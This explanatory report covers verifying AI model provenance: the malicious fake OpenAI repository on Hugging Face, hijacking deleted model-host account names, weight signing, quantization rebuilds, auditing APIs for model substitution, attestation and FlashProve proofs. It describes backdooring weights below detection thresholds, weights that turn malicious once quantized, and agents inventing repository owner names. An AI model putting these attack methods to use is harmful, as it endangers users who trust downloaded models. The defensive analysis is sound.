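On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, last name and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown.

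The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested it verified a checksum. The function actually switched off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and Mac, the command failed silently.

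Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. A reviewer who recorded the files' hashes could have detected later changes to the script, but not to what it downloaded.

HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account. The repositories dated from 24 April and had names referring to models including DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

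Checking for misspellings of "OpenAI" would not have exposed "Open-OSS". Users had to know which account OpenAI really uses, and the easiest way to find out was to follow a link from OpenAI's website.

### Account names that change hands

Even the correct account name can become dangerous later. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name.

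Suppose lab C buys lab B, moves lab B's models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so existing software keeps working. An attacker then registers lab B's old account name and uploads an altered model under the same model name. This breaks the redirect, so requests for the old name return the attacker's model. Users notice no interruption. If lab B had deleted its models instead of moving them, downloads would have failed until the attacker uploaded the altered model, which would have given users some warning.

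Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed several models as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names, uploaded a model containing a hidden program and deployed it through Vertex AI. The program gave them remote control of the model's container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They also found vulnerable models on Google's Kaggle and vulnerable references in thousands of open-source projects.

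Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reported that the researchers had also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but described a change only at Google. A daily scan may still miss a deleted account if someone else takes over the name before the next scan, because the account would appear to exist.

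Microsoft's catalogue has since changed, though not explicitly in response to this research. In July, Hugging Face (2026) described a new collection of its models on Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft downloads the weights once, compares them with the published model card and serves its own stored copy. Someone who later takes over the account name can't change that copy. But if the takeover came first, Microsoft could store the attacker's model. The comparison might not help then, because the attacker would have written the model card too. The collection also excludes models that need to run outside code when they load, unless someone has carefully reviewed that code. This rule should stop many hidden programs.

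The simplest remedy would be for hosts never to reissue the names of widely used models. GitHub has a similar rule for public container images (packaged programs). When an account changes its name, GitHub permanently retires the old names of any of its images with more than 5,000 downloads, according to GitHub's *Username reference*. But *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) notes that the name of a deleted GitHub account becomes available again after 90 days.

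### Which checks would have worked

The fake repository had the wrong name, while a re-registered account has the right name and the wrong owner. Different checks therefore catch them.

| Check | Fake OpenAI repository | Re-registered account |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity and model card | Passes | The card passes, but download counts may look low |
| Hashes on the download page | Passes | Passes |
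| Account name against the lab's website | Fails | Passes if the website still gives the old name |
| Verified badge | Should fail | Should fail, but a program won't see it |
| A commit recorded earlier | No earlier commit to compare | Fails, or returns the original files |
| Signature against the lab's known key | Fails | Fails |

Each commit's identifier is a hash that fixes one exact version of a repository. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to put this identifier in their software so that the software requests that version instead of the latest one. An attacker who takes over an account can't create a different model with the same identifier. If the attacker uploads the project's old history, the request returns the original files. This protects existing users until they want an update, when they have to decide whether the account still belongs to the lab.

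Checking a signature works in both cases if the lab signs its models and the user knows its key. It doesn't help if the attacker takes over the lab's real release system. *ToolFlood* (2026) cites a case from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the TanStack project's release system and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Users who checked the packages' origin would have found valid evidence that they came from TanStack.

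### Where a lab can publish its key

A user who doesn't yet know a lab's key has to get it from somewhere, and each source has a weak point.

| Source of the key | Single point of failure |
|---|---|
| Lab's website | The web server |
| DNS record | The account that manages the lab's domain |
| security.txt file | The web server |
| First-use pinning | The first contact |
| Model host | The host |
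| Registry that signs what it distributes | The registry |

A lab's website is the easiest place for users to find its key. An intruder who can edit the page can replace the key, and new users will have no reason to suspect the change.

Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find websites, and it can also hold short pieces of text. The blogger meawoppl suggests that labs use it to publish a key for each model and keep old keys under dated names, so that people can still check old signatures. The proposal is about signing models' answers, which meawoppl says no major lab does, but the same method would work for releases. An extension called DNSSEC signs the records, which lets a user's computer detect a forged reply. DNSSEC doesn't protect against someone who logs in to the lab's DNS account and changes the record.

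Publishing a key both on the lab's website and in DNS protects against an intruder who controls only the web server. It gives much less protection against one who controls the domain, who can change the DNS record and send visitors to a copy of the website.

A security.txt file tells researchers how to report security flaws to an organisation. *RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich) recommends signing the file and including its proper web address, so that an attacker can't pass off a copy on another site as authentic. OpenAI signs its file and links to an encryption key on one of its own domains. A version that OpenAI signed in March 2025 lacks the expiry date the standard requires, so readers can't tell how long OpenAI meant it to remain valid. Anthropic publishes an unsigned file without a key.

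Neither file has instructions for checking a model. OpenAI's encryption key is for sending reports confidentially, and Foudil and Shafranovich warn readers not to assume that such a key was also used to sign the file. They leave readers to decide whether to trust either key. They also note that someone who breaks into the website can change the file, and suggest comparing it with historical records. A lab could add its release key to security.txt, but users would still need another source to confirm it.

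With first-use pinning, the user's software saves a key's fingerprint the first time it sees the key and rejects any other key after that:

accept if new fingerprint = saved fingerprint

The method protects returning users well, even if an attacker later takes over the website. It gives no protection on the first visit, when the software may save an attacker's key and then reject the real one. A lab that replaces its key for ordinary reasons will also trigger a warning. The lab can make this less confusing by signing the new key with the old one. Users should treat an unexplained change as a possible attack.

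A model host could display each lab's key on the lab's account page. This would be convenient, but anyone who took over an account could probably change the key shown there, and an intruder at the host could change the key shown for every lab.

### Registries that sign what they distribute

A registry (a store for models or software) can also sign the files it distributes, as NVIDIA does for its catalogue. Users then need only the registry's key, but they have to rely on the registry to identify each publisher correctly.

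*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes two signatures for each package. The publisher signs the package, then the registry checks that signature, confirms that the publisher may use the package's name, and adds its own. The user's software saves the registry's fingerprint and a list of the names the registry may supply.

McCann mainly addresses dependency confusion, in which an attacker uploads a package to a public registry under the same name as a private package in a company's own registry. If the public package has a higher version number, the company's software may select it. McCann compared eight software systems, including npm and PyPI, and found that none required both signatures and had users' software enforce them.

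The paper gives this upper limit on the chance of a successful attack:

P(attack) ≤ P(altered settings) × P(stolen registry key)

The formula gives zero because it assumes that attackers can't steal the registry's key. This is too optimistic if the saved fingerprint is in the same settings file as the list of names, because an attacker who can edit that file can insert a malicious registry's fingerprint without stealing any key. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate protected file, which largely removes this problem.

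McCann excludes misleading names from the design's scope, so the design would not have stopped the fake OpenAI repository. The registry would have correctly certified that the account Open-OSS published the file. A re-registered account could also pass if the registry let the new owner use the old name and the user had saved only the registry's fingerprint. To prevent this, either the registry has to retire old names or the user has to save the publisher's key as well.

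### Why the host's own checksum is weak evidence

If the host supplies both a model and its checksum, an intruder who controls the host can replace both, and the user's computer will still find a match.

After the intrusion into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users could check their own copy of a model for tampering if they had saved its hash before the intrusion, or if they had the developer's signature and a key from another source. Users who had only the hash currently on the site had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

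The same problem limits recorded commits. An honest host will return the version that the user's software requests, but a breached host could return something else under the same identifier, so the software has to recalculate the hashes itself. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* likewise distinguishes the checksum comparison that its software performs automatically from the signature check that users can run themselves.

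### Downloading a model from an unfamiliar lab

Suppose Maya wants a speech model from Larkspur, a small fictional lab she has never dealt with. She searches the model host and finds two accounts, "larkspur" and "larkspur-ai". The first has far more downloads, and both model cards link to Larkspur's website.

The download counts don't tell her much, since the fake OpenAI repository also looked popular. Anyone can link to a real lab's website, so she needs a link from Larkspur's website to its account. She also shouldn't ask an AI agent for the account name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that agents asked to fetch a project from GitHub sometimes invent its owner's name, and an attacker could register some of those names.

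Maya downloads a paper about the model from the conference's own site and finds the lab's domain in it. Larkspur's website links to the account "larkspur-ai" and gives the fingerprint of its release key. An internet archive's copy of the page from three months earlier shows the same fingerprint. An attacker who broke into the website last week could not easily have changed the archived copy.

She downloads the model, sets the signing software to accept only the key with that fingerprint, and runs the check. If it succeeds, she saves the fingerprint, the commit identifier and her own hash of the files. She can then check the next release against the saved key without repeating the search.

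If there is no archived page, she could phone someone who has used Larkspur's models for months and ask them to read out the fingerprint they saved. If the archived and current fingerprints differ, she should look for a notice of the change signed with the old key, and wait if she can't find one.

If Larkspur doesn't sign its models, Maya can still follow the website's link to the right account and record the commit, but she has to trust the host to deliver what Larkspur uploaded. She can limit the damage by not running scripts from the repository and by testing the model on a computer that holds no passwords or private data.

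Passing every check shows Maya only that the model came from the people who control the domain in the paper and the key on that domain's website. Fraudsters who set up Larkspur a year ago and wrote the paper themselves would also pass. Larkspur doesn't have the years of dealings with other people that a user can draw on when checking OpenAI's domain, so Maya also needs to find out who works there and whether anyone she trusts has dealt with them.

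## Whether the model in use is the one that was signed

A user can have the lab's real key and a valid signature and still run a different model. Many people download a quantized copy that someone else made from the signed weights. Others send their questions to a company's server and never receive the model file. The lab's signature covers neither the copy nor the server, so users need further evidence that the model they use is the one the lab signed, or was made from it.

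### Rebuilding a quantized copy

Quantized copies often use about 4 bits for each weight instead of 16, so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally, uses a file format called GGUF for these copies. In the common 4-bit formats, the program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and stores every weight as a small whole number, or code:

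weight ≈ scale × code

The program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. The copier can guide this search with an importance matrix, a set of statistics collected by running the model on sample text.

The surest way to check a copy is to repeat the process on the lab's signed weights and compare hashes. Free-software projects already check programs this way, and more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release came out identical in rebuild tests. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai reported how many popular quantized models allow the same check. They took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August, excluded two that had no GGUF weight file, and examined one file from each of the other 198. Their independent verifiability rate is

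files an outsider can rebuild bit for bit ÷ files evaluated

A repository counted as verifiable only if it disclosed the source weights, the version of the quantizing program, any importance matrix, and the build environment, including the compiler and the type of processor. None of the 198 repositories disclosed all four.

Liu and Tsai checked whether each repository gave enough information to rebuild its file, but did not try to rebuild all 198. A GGUF file could not pass on its own because the format has no field for the build environment. Copiers could have put the details in the model card, but only 19 cards named the llama.cpp release and none gave the full environment. The source weights and calibration data were available for 111 to 148 of the models, depending on how strictly one counts. The zero passes therefore reflect poor record-keeping and are not evidence that anyone tampered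 with the files.

In a smaller trial, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only the model cards, they could reproduce one. After they supplied two settings that the cards left out, seven matched exactly on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, and five matched on Arm processors.

One setting was the recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" names a standard preset, but the copier had stored some parts of the newer models at higher precision than the preset does. The other was floating-point contraction, which determines whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and then adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives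 0.0088. During the search for a scale, such a difference can decide between two nearly tied candidates and change the stored weights.

In a separate test, turning contraction off made the two types of processor produce the same output for all four formats. The change worsened a standard measure of the model's predictions by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. However, llama.cpp does not turn contraction off by default. The eighth file came from an older release that adapts to the machine it is compiled on, and Liu and Tsai never found the copier's exact environment.

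Copiers also have to publish the importance matrix itself. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data.

### What the copier's signature adds

A copier's signature identifies the copier but can't show that the copy is faithful, because nothing connects it to the lab's signature, which is on a different file. It is still useful because users can recognise a copier whose earlier work was reliable and blame the right person if something goes wrong.

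To connect the two files, Liu and Tsai want whoever makes the copy to sign a list of everything that went into it: the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the build environment and other parts such as the chat template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a transparency log. Most users could then look up the results instead of rebuilding the model themselves.

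The model in use has to match the signed one exactly, because an approximate comparison leaves room for tampering. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, an honest rebuild on a different setup slightly changed 0.22% of the weights. A checker who tolerates that much variation could miss about two million small edits, and far fewer can do harm if they are chosen carefully. Liu and Tsai altered the numbers for a single word, keeping each change below their detection threshold, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

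Even an exact rebuild shows only that the copier quantized the weights faithfully. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them, and an honest copier will then reproduce the attack. The rebuild should also start from the lab's own signed file, because copiers often make their own 16-bit conversion before quantizing. For one repository, Liu and Tsai converted the developer's original weights and got exactly the copier's 16-bit file, so the whole chain can be checked for at least some models.

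### Comparing weights for family resemblance

Even when nobody can rebuild a copy, a user can check whether its weights descend from the lab's. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes a tool that first compares two models' architectures. If that doesn't settle the question, the tool compares five features of their weights. One is how the numbers representing different words relate to each other, a pattern that survives further training. Another is the direct correlation between weights in matching layers, which is close to zero for models that different teams trained separately. The tool combines the features into a score between 0 and 1 and counts a pair as related at 0.70 or above.

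Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. It classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly (96.4%). The published error rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. The tool recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized version.

This tolerance is useful for checking whether a lab has presented someone else's model as its own. The AI coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, from a Chinese developer, and a tool like Cisco's could detect such a relationship in published weights. But the same tolerance makes a high score poor evidence that a copy is faithful. A copy backdoored by changing a few weights still closely resembles the original, so it would probably score about as well as an unaltered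 one.

### Auditing a service through its answers

Users of an API can check which model they are getting only by testing its answers, as Zhang and colleagues did when they audited shadow APIs. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for one request in ten is harder to catch than one that does so every time, because no single answer reveals the substitution.

*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes an audit for this case. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how unusual each answer is. The score depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and an honest provider may use a temperature the auditor doesn't know. The auditor therefore scores each answer over a range of temperatures and counts those that stay above 3 throughout. Answers from the real model should look normal at some temperature, while a substitute tends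 to produce some that look odd at every temperature. The auditor then compares the count with a threshold based on the real model's answers under many legitimate settings.

An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

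These rates are good enough to start an investigation but not to accuse anyone. If five of 100 providers substitute a tenth of their answers, an audit with a 69% detection rate would catch three or four of them. At the highest false-alarm rate, it would also flag six or seven of the 95 honest providers, so most of the alarms would be false. Repeating the audit may not help much, because an unusual but legitimate setup could trigger a false alarm every time.

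Quantization by the provider can sometimes be detected from a model's text, but not always. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (July 2026) reports that a simple text classifier perfectly separated 4-bit from 16-bit answers for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

Auditors with more information can do much better. Token-DiFR, a method described by the research programme MATS, detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. But such methods require the model's weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Customers of a closed model have neither, so they need evidence from the provider.

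### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose Maya uses lab B's open-weight model through a hosting company and wants evidence that the company's server has loaded the weights lab B signed. If the server has suitable hardware, the check can work like this:

1. Maya's software sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The company can't reply with a report it saved last month, because the old report lacks this number.
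2. The server measures, or hashes, the software it starts. That software hashes the weights before loading them and adds the result to the measurements.
3. The processor signs the measurements together with the challenge and a new public key belonging to the protected software. It uses a private key that the manufacturer has certified. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
4. Maya's software follows the certificates back to the manufacturers and checks that nobody has revoked them. It then compares the measurements with its policy, which lists the software she accepts and the weight hashes from lab B's signed manifest.
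5. If everything matches, her software encrypts the prompt with the public key from the report, and the answer comes back over the same protected connection.

The last step prevents the company from showing her a report from one machine and answering from another. The second step is just as important, because the approved program could load any weights it found on the disk, and a report that covers only the software wouldn't show which model was loaded.

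Most current services use attestation for privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offer it so that customers can check which code will read their prompts. OpenAI said in November that it was testing something similar. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on tools to protect its users' data and its model weights. The same hardware could also help show which model is running, as long as the attestation reports cover the weights.

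Attestation adds little computing overhead. Song cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100 GPU in which the protected mode reduced output by 2.9% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one. However, Song says the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A lab may also want attestation to protect weights it gives to a customer. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that keeps a model encrypted until the customer's machine proves it meets the lab's conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor, and the GPU if the lab requires it, signs a report that combines the challenge, a measurement of the running software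 and a key for secure delivery. The broker checks the report and its certificates, then encrypts the model's decryption key so that only that software can use it. If anything doesn't match, the broker withholds the key.

The lab can withdraw access if conditions change. This should stop the broker from releasing the key again, but the lab still relies on the approved software to discard a key it already has.

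OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public test suite proves much less, because all 91 of its tests use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary program with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests shows that a developer's code follows the rules, but the developer still has to test the machine that will hold the weights.

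The standard also covers only what the lab needs to know, which is that approved software is about to open its model. A user who sends that server a question needs a separate report, tied to the user's own connection, before concluding that the answer came from that model.

### How attestation fails in practice

Providers can have the right hardware and not use it properly. Miller describes a breach at Phala, where the affected server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the hardware did not protect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, stopped sending traffic to Phala in November.

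An attestation can also accurately describe flawed software. NEAR AI used SGLang, an open-source program for running models, inside its protected machines. SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights, and anyone who can reach it can make the server run their own code. The function should require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second bug to reach one of SGLang's administrative functions and ran malicious code. An attestation based on measurements at start-up would have matched the approved software throughout the attack.

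Volunteers had reviewed this software, and one group had warned in August that the functions needed no password, but it missed the two further steps that made the attack possible. According to Miller, the software behind these services has had only one professional audit, in 2025, of a component that several of them share. Users who accept a measurement because it is on a published list are relying on reviews like these.

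Physical attacks are a more basic limit. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat the protection of confidential computing chips. Help Net Security notes that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has already extracted the key that made it. A dishonest provider could use an extracted key to sign a report listing any software and weights it liked, and the provider often has the necessary access because the machine is in its own building. Attestation therefore protects better against a remote intruder or a careless employee than against a determined provider.

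### FlashProve and proofs for each reply

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the machine. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype it built with researchers from institutions including EPFL and MIT. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that such a system lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. A commitment resembles a hash of the weights, but the provider can also use it to prove statements about the weights without revealing them.

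*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) gives the general form of the check:

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π) → accept or reject

Here A is the model's architecture, x is the prompt, y is the reply, Com(W) is the published commitment to the weights and π is the proof. The checker accepts if some weights both match the commitment and make the architecture produce y from x.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a test from the 1970s, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, shows how to check a product cheaply. Suppose a provider says that

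[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The checker picks two random numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies them by the second matrix to get (17, 23). Multiplying that by the first matrix gives (63, 143). The claimed answer times (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so it passes. If the provider had put 51 in place of 50, the claimed answer would have given (63, 145) and failed. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications and this test takes three million. A false answer can pass by luck, but this is extremely unlikely if the checker draws the random numbers from a large enough range.

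FlashProve's checks are more complicated because the checker must not see the weights, but they also rely on random tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Nobody has to send these tests, because the provider derives them by hashing what it has already committed to. The provider therefore can't choose a convenient calculation after seeing them.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these costs:

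| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Downloading the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| One proof, for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |

A customer can check a proof on an ordinary computer, although 19 MB is a lot to download with a few paragraphs of text. The provider has to do much more computation. Producing the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a standard program for running models, needs to process the same text. Few providers would accept that much extra computation for every reply, but an evaluator might need only a few hundred proofs.

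FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, that would take about nine seconds. The company Attestable has reported 53 to 77 tokens per second on a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* puts Attestable's checking time at less than a second for sequences of up to 16,000 tokens. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

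### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve proves calculations in whole numbers, but companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds constantly. The results differ slightly, as they do between two builds of llama.cpp, and this can change which word the model ranks first. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number model. None of the replies matched that model's top-ranked word at every position.

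This result is expected even if the two versions almost always agree. If they had an independent 99% chance of agreeing on each token, a 300-token reply would match in full only about 5% of the time. An honest provider running the usual software would therefore fail a strict check on most long replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that even the same commercial API can give different answers to the same question at temperature 0, when the model should always choose the most likely token.

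A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version, but it would also have to give up random sampling, because FlashProve covers only deterministic replies. FlashProve has a looser policy that accepts some departures from the model's first choice, but Ticong points out that this policy does not establish how the provider generated the text. A cheaper model that usually chooses the same words might pass it.

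Users also need to know which tokens a proof covers. If it covers only half of a reply, the provider could have used anything to write the other half. Anthropic's main benchmark checked one generated token per request, although checking all of them made no measurable difference to the speed.

The commitment has to come from someone the user trusts. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that a provider can commit to weights that make most of a large model's calculation trivial, and the proof will correctly confirm that the reply came from those weights. If lab B signs its commitment with its release key, users can reject any other commitment. An evaluator who records the commitment during testing could later check whether the public service uses the same model, which is one of the uses Anthropic suggests.

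The prototype is also limited to 1,024 tokens of context, far less than a normal conversation, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae adds that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Anthropic used the proof-checking language Lean to prove the protocol's main security properties. These proofs do not cover the fast verifier that people would use every day, though it agreed with a slower Lean version on every test proof.

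Nobody has announced plans to use FlashProve in a commercial service. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that the researchers describe the release as an intermediate step, and the code's page calls it an unmaintained research project.

### Proving a sample of the calculation

Song's FlashProve-Next, also from November, tries to solve the mismatch by leaving the provider's normal software unchanged. The server records intermediate results while it answers, and the provider commits to these results afterwards. A hash then selects some pieces of the calculation for checking. The provider proves that each selected piece is correct to within the rounding error its hardware normally produces. Since every check starts from the server's recorded numbers, small errors don't build up from one piece to the next.

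If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that k random checks catch it is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

Song's default setting uses 105 checks in each of three groups to detect cheating that affects at least half of the calculation. Such cheating has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing one group. The margin is this large because a provider can keep changing its commitment until the hash selects favourable pieces. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is only about 1 in 2⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

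The default also lets a provider skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly every piece of the calculation. A customer who wants to detect cheating on a tenth of it needs 2,073 checks instead of 315, which makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

In tests on five models, the system did not wrongly reject any of about 1.85 million honest pieces of matrix calculation. But it is still slow, taking about 570 seconds to prove one reply that a small model with 0.6 billion parameters generated in 5.5 seconds. Even that proof used a lighter setting, with 153 checks and an outside source of randomness. Song has not yet produced a full private proof for a reply from a model with 30 billion parameters or more.

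Song therefore relies on proving about 1% of replies, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. If a provider uses a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies and the replies to be proved are picked at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is about 63% after 1,000 replies and more than 99% after 5,000. This would deter a company that serves millions of customers, but an individual customer usually gets no proof of the answer they received.

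### What each check establishes

| Check | What a successful check establishes | What the user relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File signature | The holder of the lab's key signed these exact files | The lab's key and the source it came from | Whether a quantized copy or a server uses those files |
| Rebuild | A quantized copy follows exactly from the source weights and the stated recipe | A signature on the source weights, and the rebuilder if it is someone else | Backdoors already in the source weights |
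| Hardware attestation | A machine loaded approved software and, if the report covers them, approved weights | The chip makers, the machine's physical security and reviews of the software | Flaws in the approved software, and reports signed with an extracted key |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produce the checked tokens under the proof's rules | A trustworthy source for the commitment, and a sound proof system and verifier | Tokens outside the proof, and whether the commitment is to the model the user wanted |

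## Stolen keys, dishonest insiders and broken algorithms

A release signature protects users only as long as nobody but the lab can make one. A thief can copy the signing key, an employee can misuse it, and a mathematical discovery can let outsiders forge signatures without it. Labs can prepare for all three, but they have to do most of that work before anything goes wrong.

### A false model with a genuine signature

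Suppose lab B signs its models with a long-lived key. On 10 March an intruder copies the private key from a server. On 12 March the intruder uses it to sign an altered model and uploads the model to a download site. Maya's software finds a valid signature from the key she saved months ago, and every file matches the manifest, so she can't tell the release from one made by lab B.

Lab B may discover the intrusion itself, find an unfamiliar signature in a public log, or hear from a user whose model behaves strangely. It then has to stop the thief from signing more models, find out what the thief has already signed, and move its users to a new key.

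OpenAI had similar problems twice in 2026, with the keys for its apps rather than its models. In the earlier incident, according to OpenAI's account quoted by SecurityWeek, an automated process for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a programming library. The process had access to the certificate that identifies apps as OpenAI's. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

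Five days after that deadline, OpenAI announced another exposure. Malware had reached two employees' devices and some of the source code repositories they could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories contained signing certificates for several OpenAI products. OpenAI found no malware signed in its name but replaced the certificates as a precaution.

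OpenAI waited until 12 June to revoke the old Mac certificate, because revocation could block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. In the meantime, it arranged to stop new notarizations under that certificate. Notarization is Apple's approval of an app, and Macs block apps without it by default. A thief could therefore have signed a fake ChatGPT app but could not have got Apple to approve it. OpenAI also checked past notarizations for apps it had not made, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

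The delay was reasonable because Apple's approval gave users a second layer of protection. Open-weight models usually have no equivalent approval step, so a lab that loses a release key should revoke it immediately and accept the disruption.

Replacing a key can confuse users even when the lab announces it. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a user complained that OpenAI's coding app had ended up in the trash. An Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios. Businesses that allow only listed apps also had to check their settings. OpenAI told them that its developer ID had not changed but that they needed to update any rule based on the certificate's fingerprint. Fingerprint rules are stricter than rules based on the ID, but they have to be updated each time the key changes.

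### Keeping old releases valid

After the theft, trusted timestamps let Maya reject the false model without rejecting everything lab B signed with the same key. Whenever lab B signs a release, it sends a hash of the signature to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The thief can write any date in a manifest, but an honest authority asked on 12 March will not certify that a signature existed on 1 March.

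When lab B revokes the key, it announces a cut-off: the earliest time at which the thief could have had the key. The internet's certificate specification has a field for this, called the invalidity date. Maya's software then applies the rule

accept if the signature is valid and its timestamp is earlier than the cut-off

Suppose lab B discovers the theft on 20 March. The table shows why it should not use that date as the cut-off.

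| Release | Timestamp | Cut-off at theft, 10 March | Cut-off at discovery, 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine version 1 | 1 March | Accept | Accept |
| False model | 12 March | Reject | Accept |
| Genuine version 2 | 15 March | Reject | Accept |

With the earlier cut-off, lab B has to check version 2 for tampering and sign it again with the new key. If investigators can't date the theft, the cut-off has to go back to the last time the lab is sure the key was safe. Genuine releases without a timestamp also need new signatures, because Maya can't tell them apart from backdated forgeries.

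*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard, recommends trusted timestamps to prevent backdating. But if someone steals a key that signs a model's answers, users following the draft would reject everything signed with that key, including genuine answers from before the theft. The draft also puts revocation notices on the same website as the lab's keys, so an intruder who controls the site can hide both.

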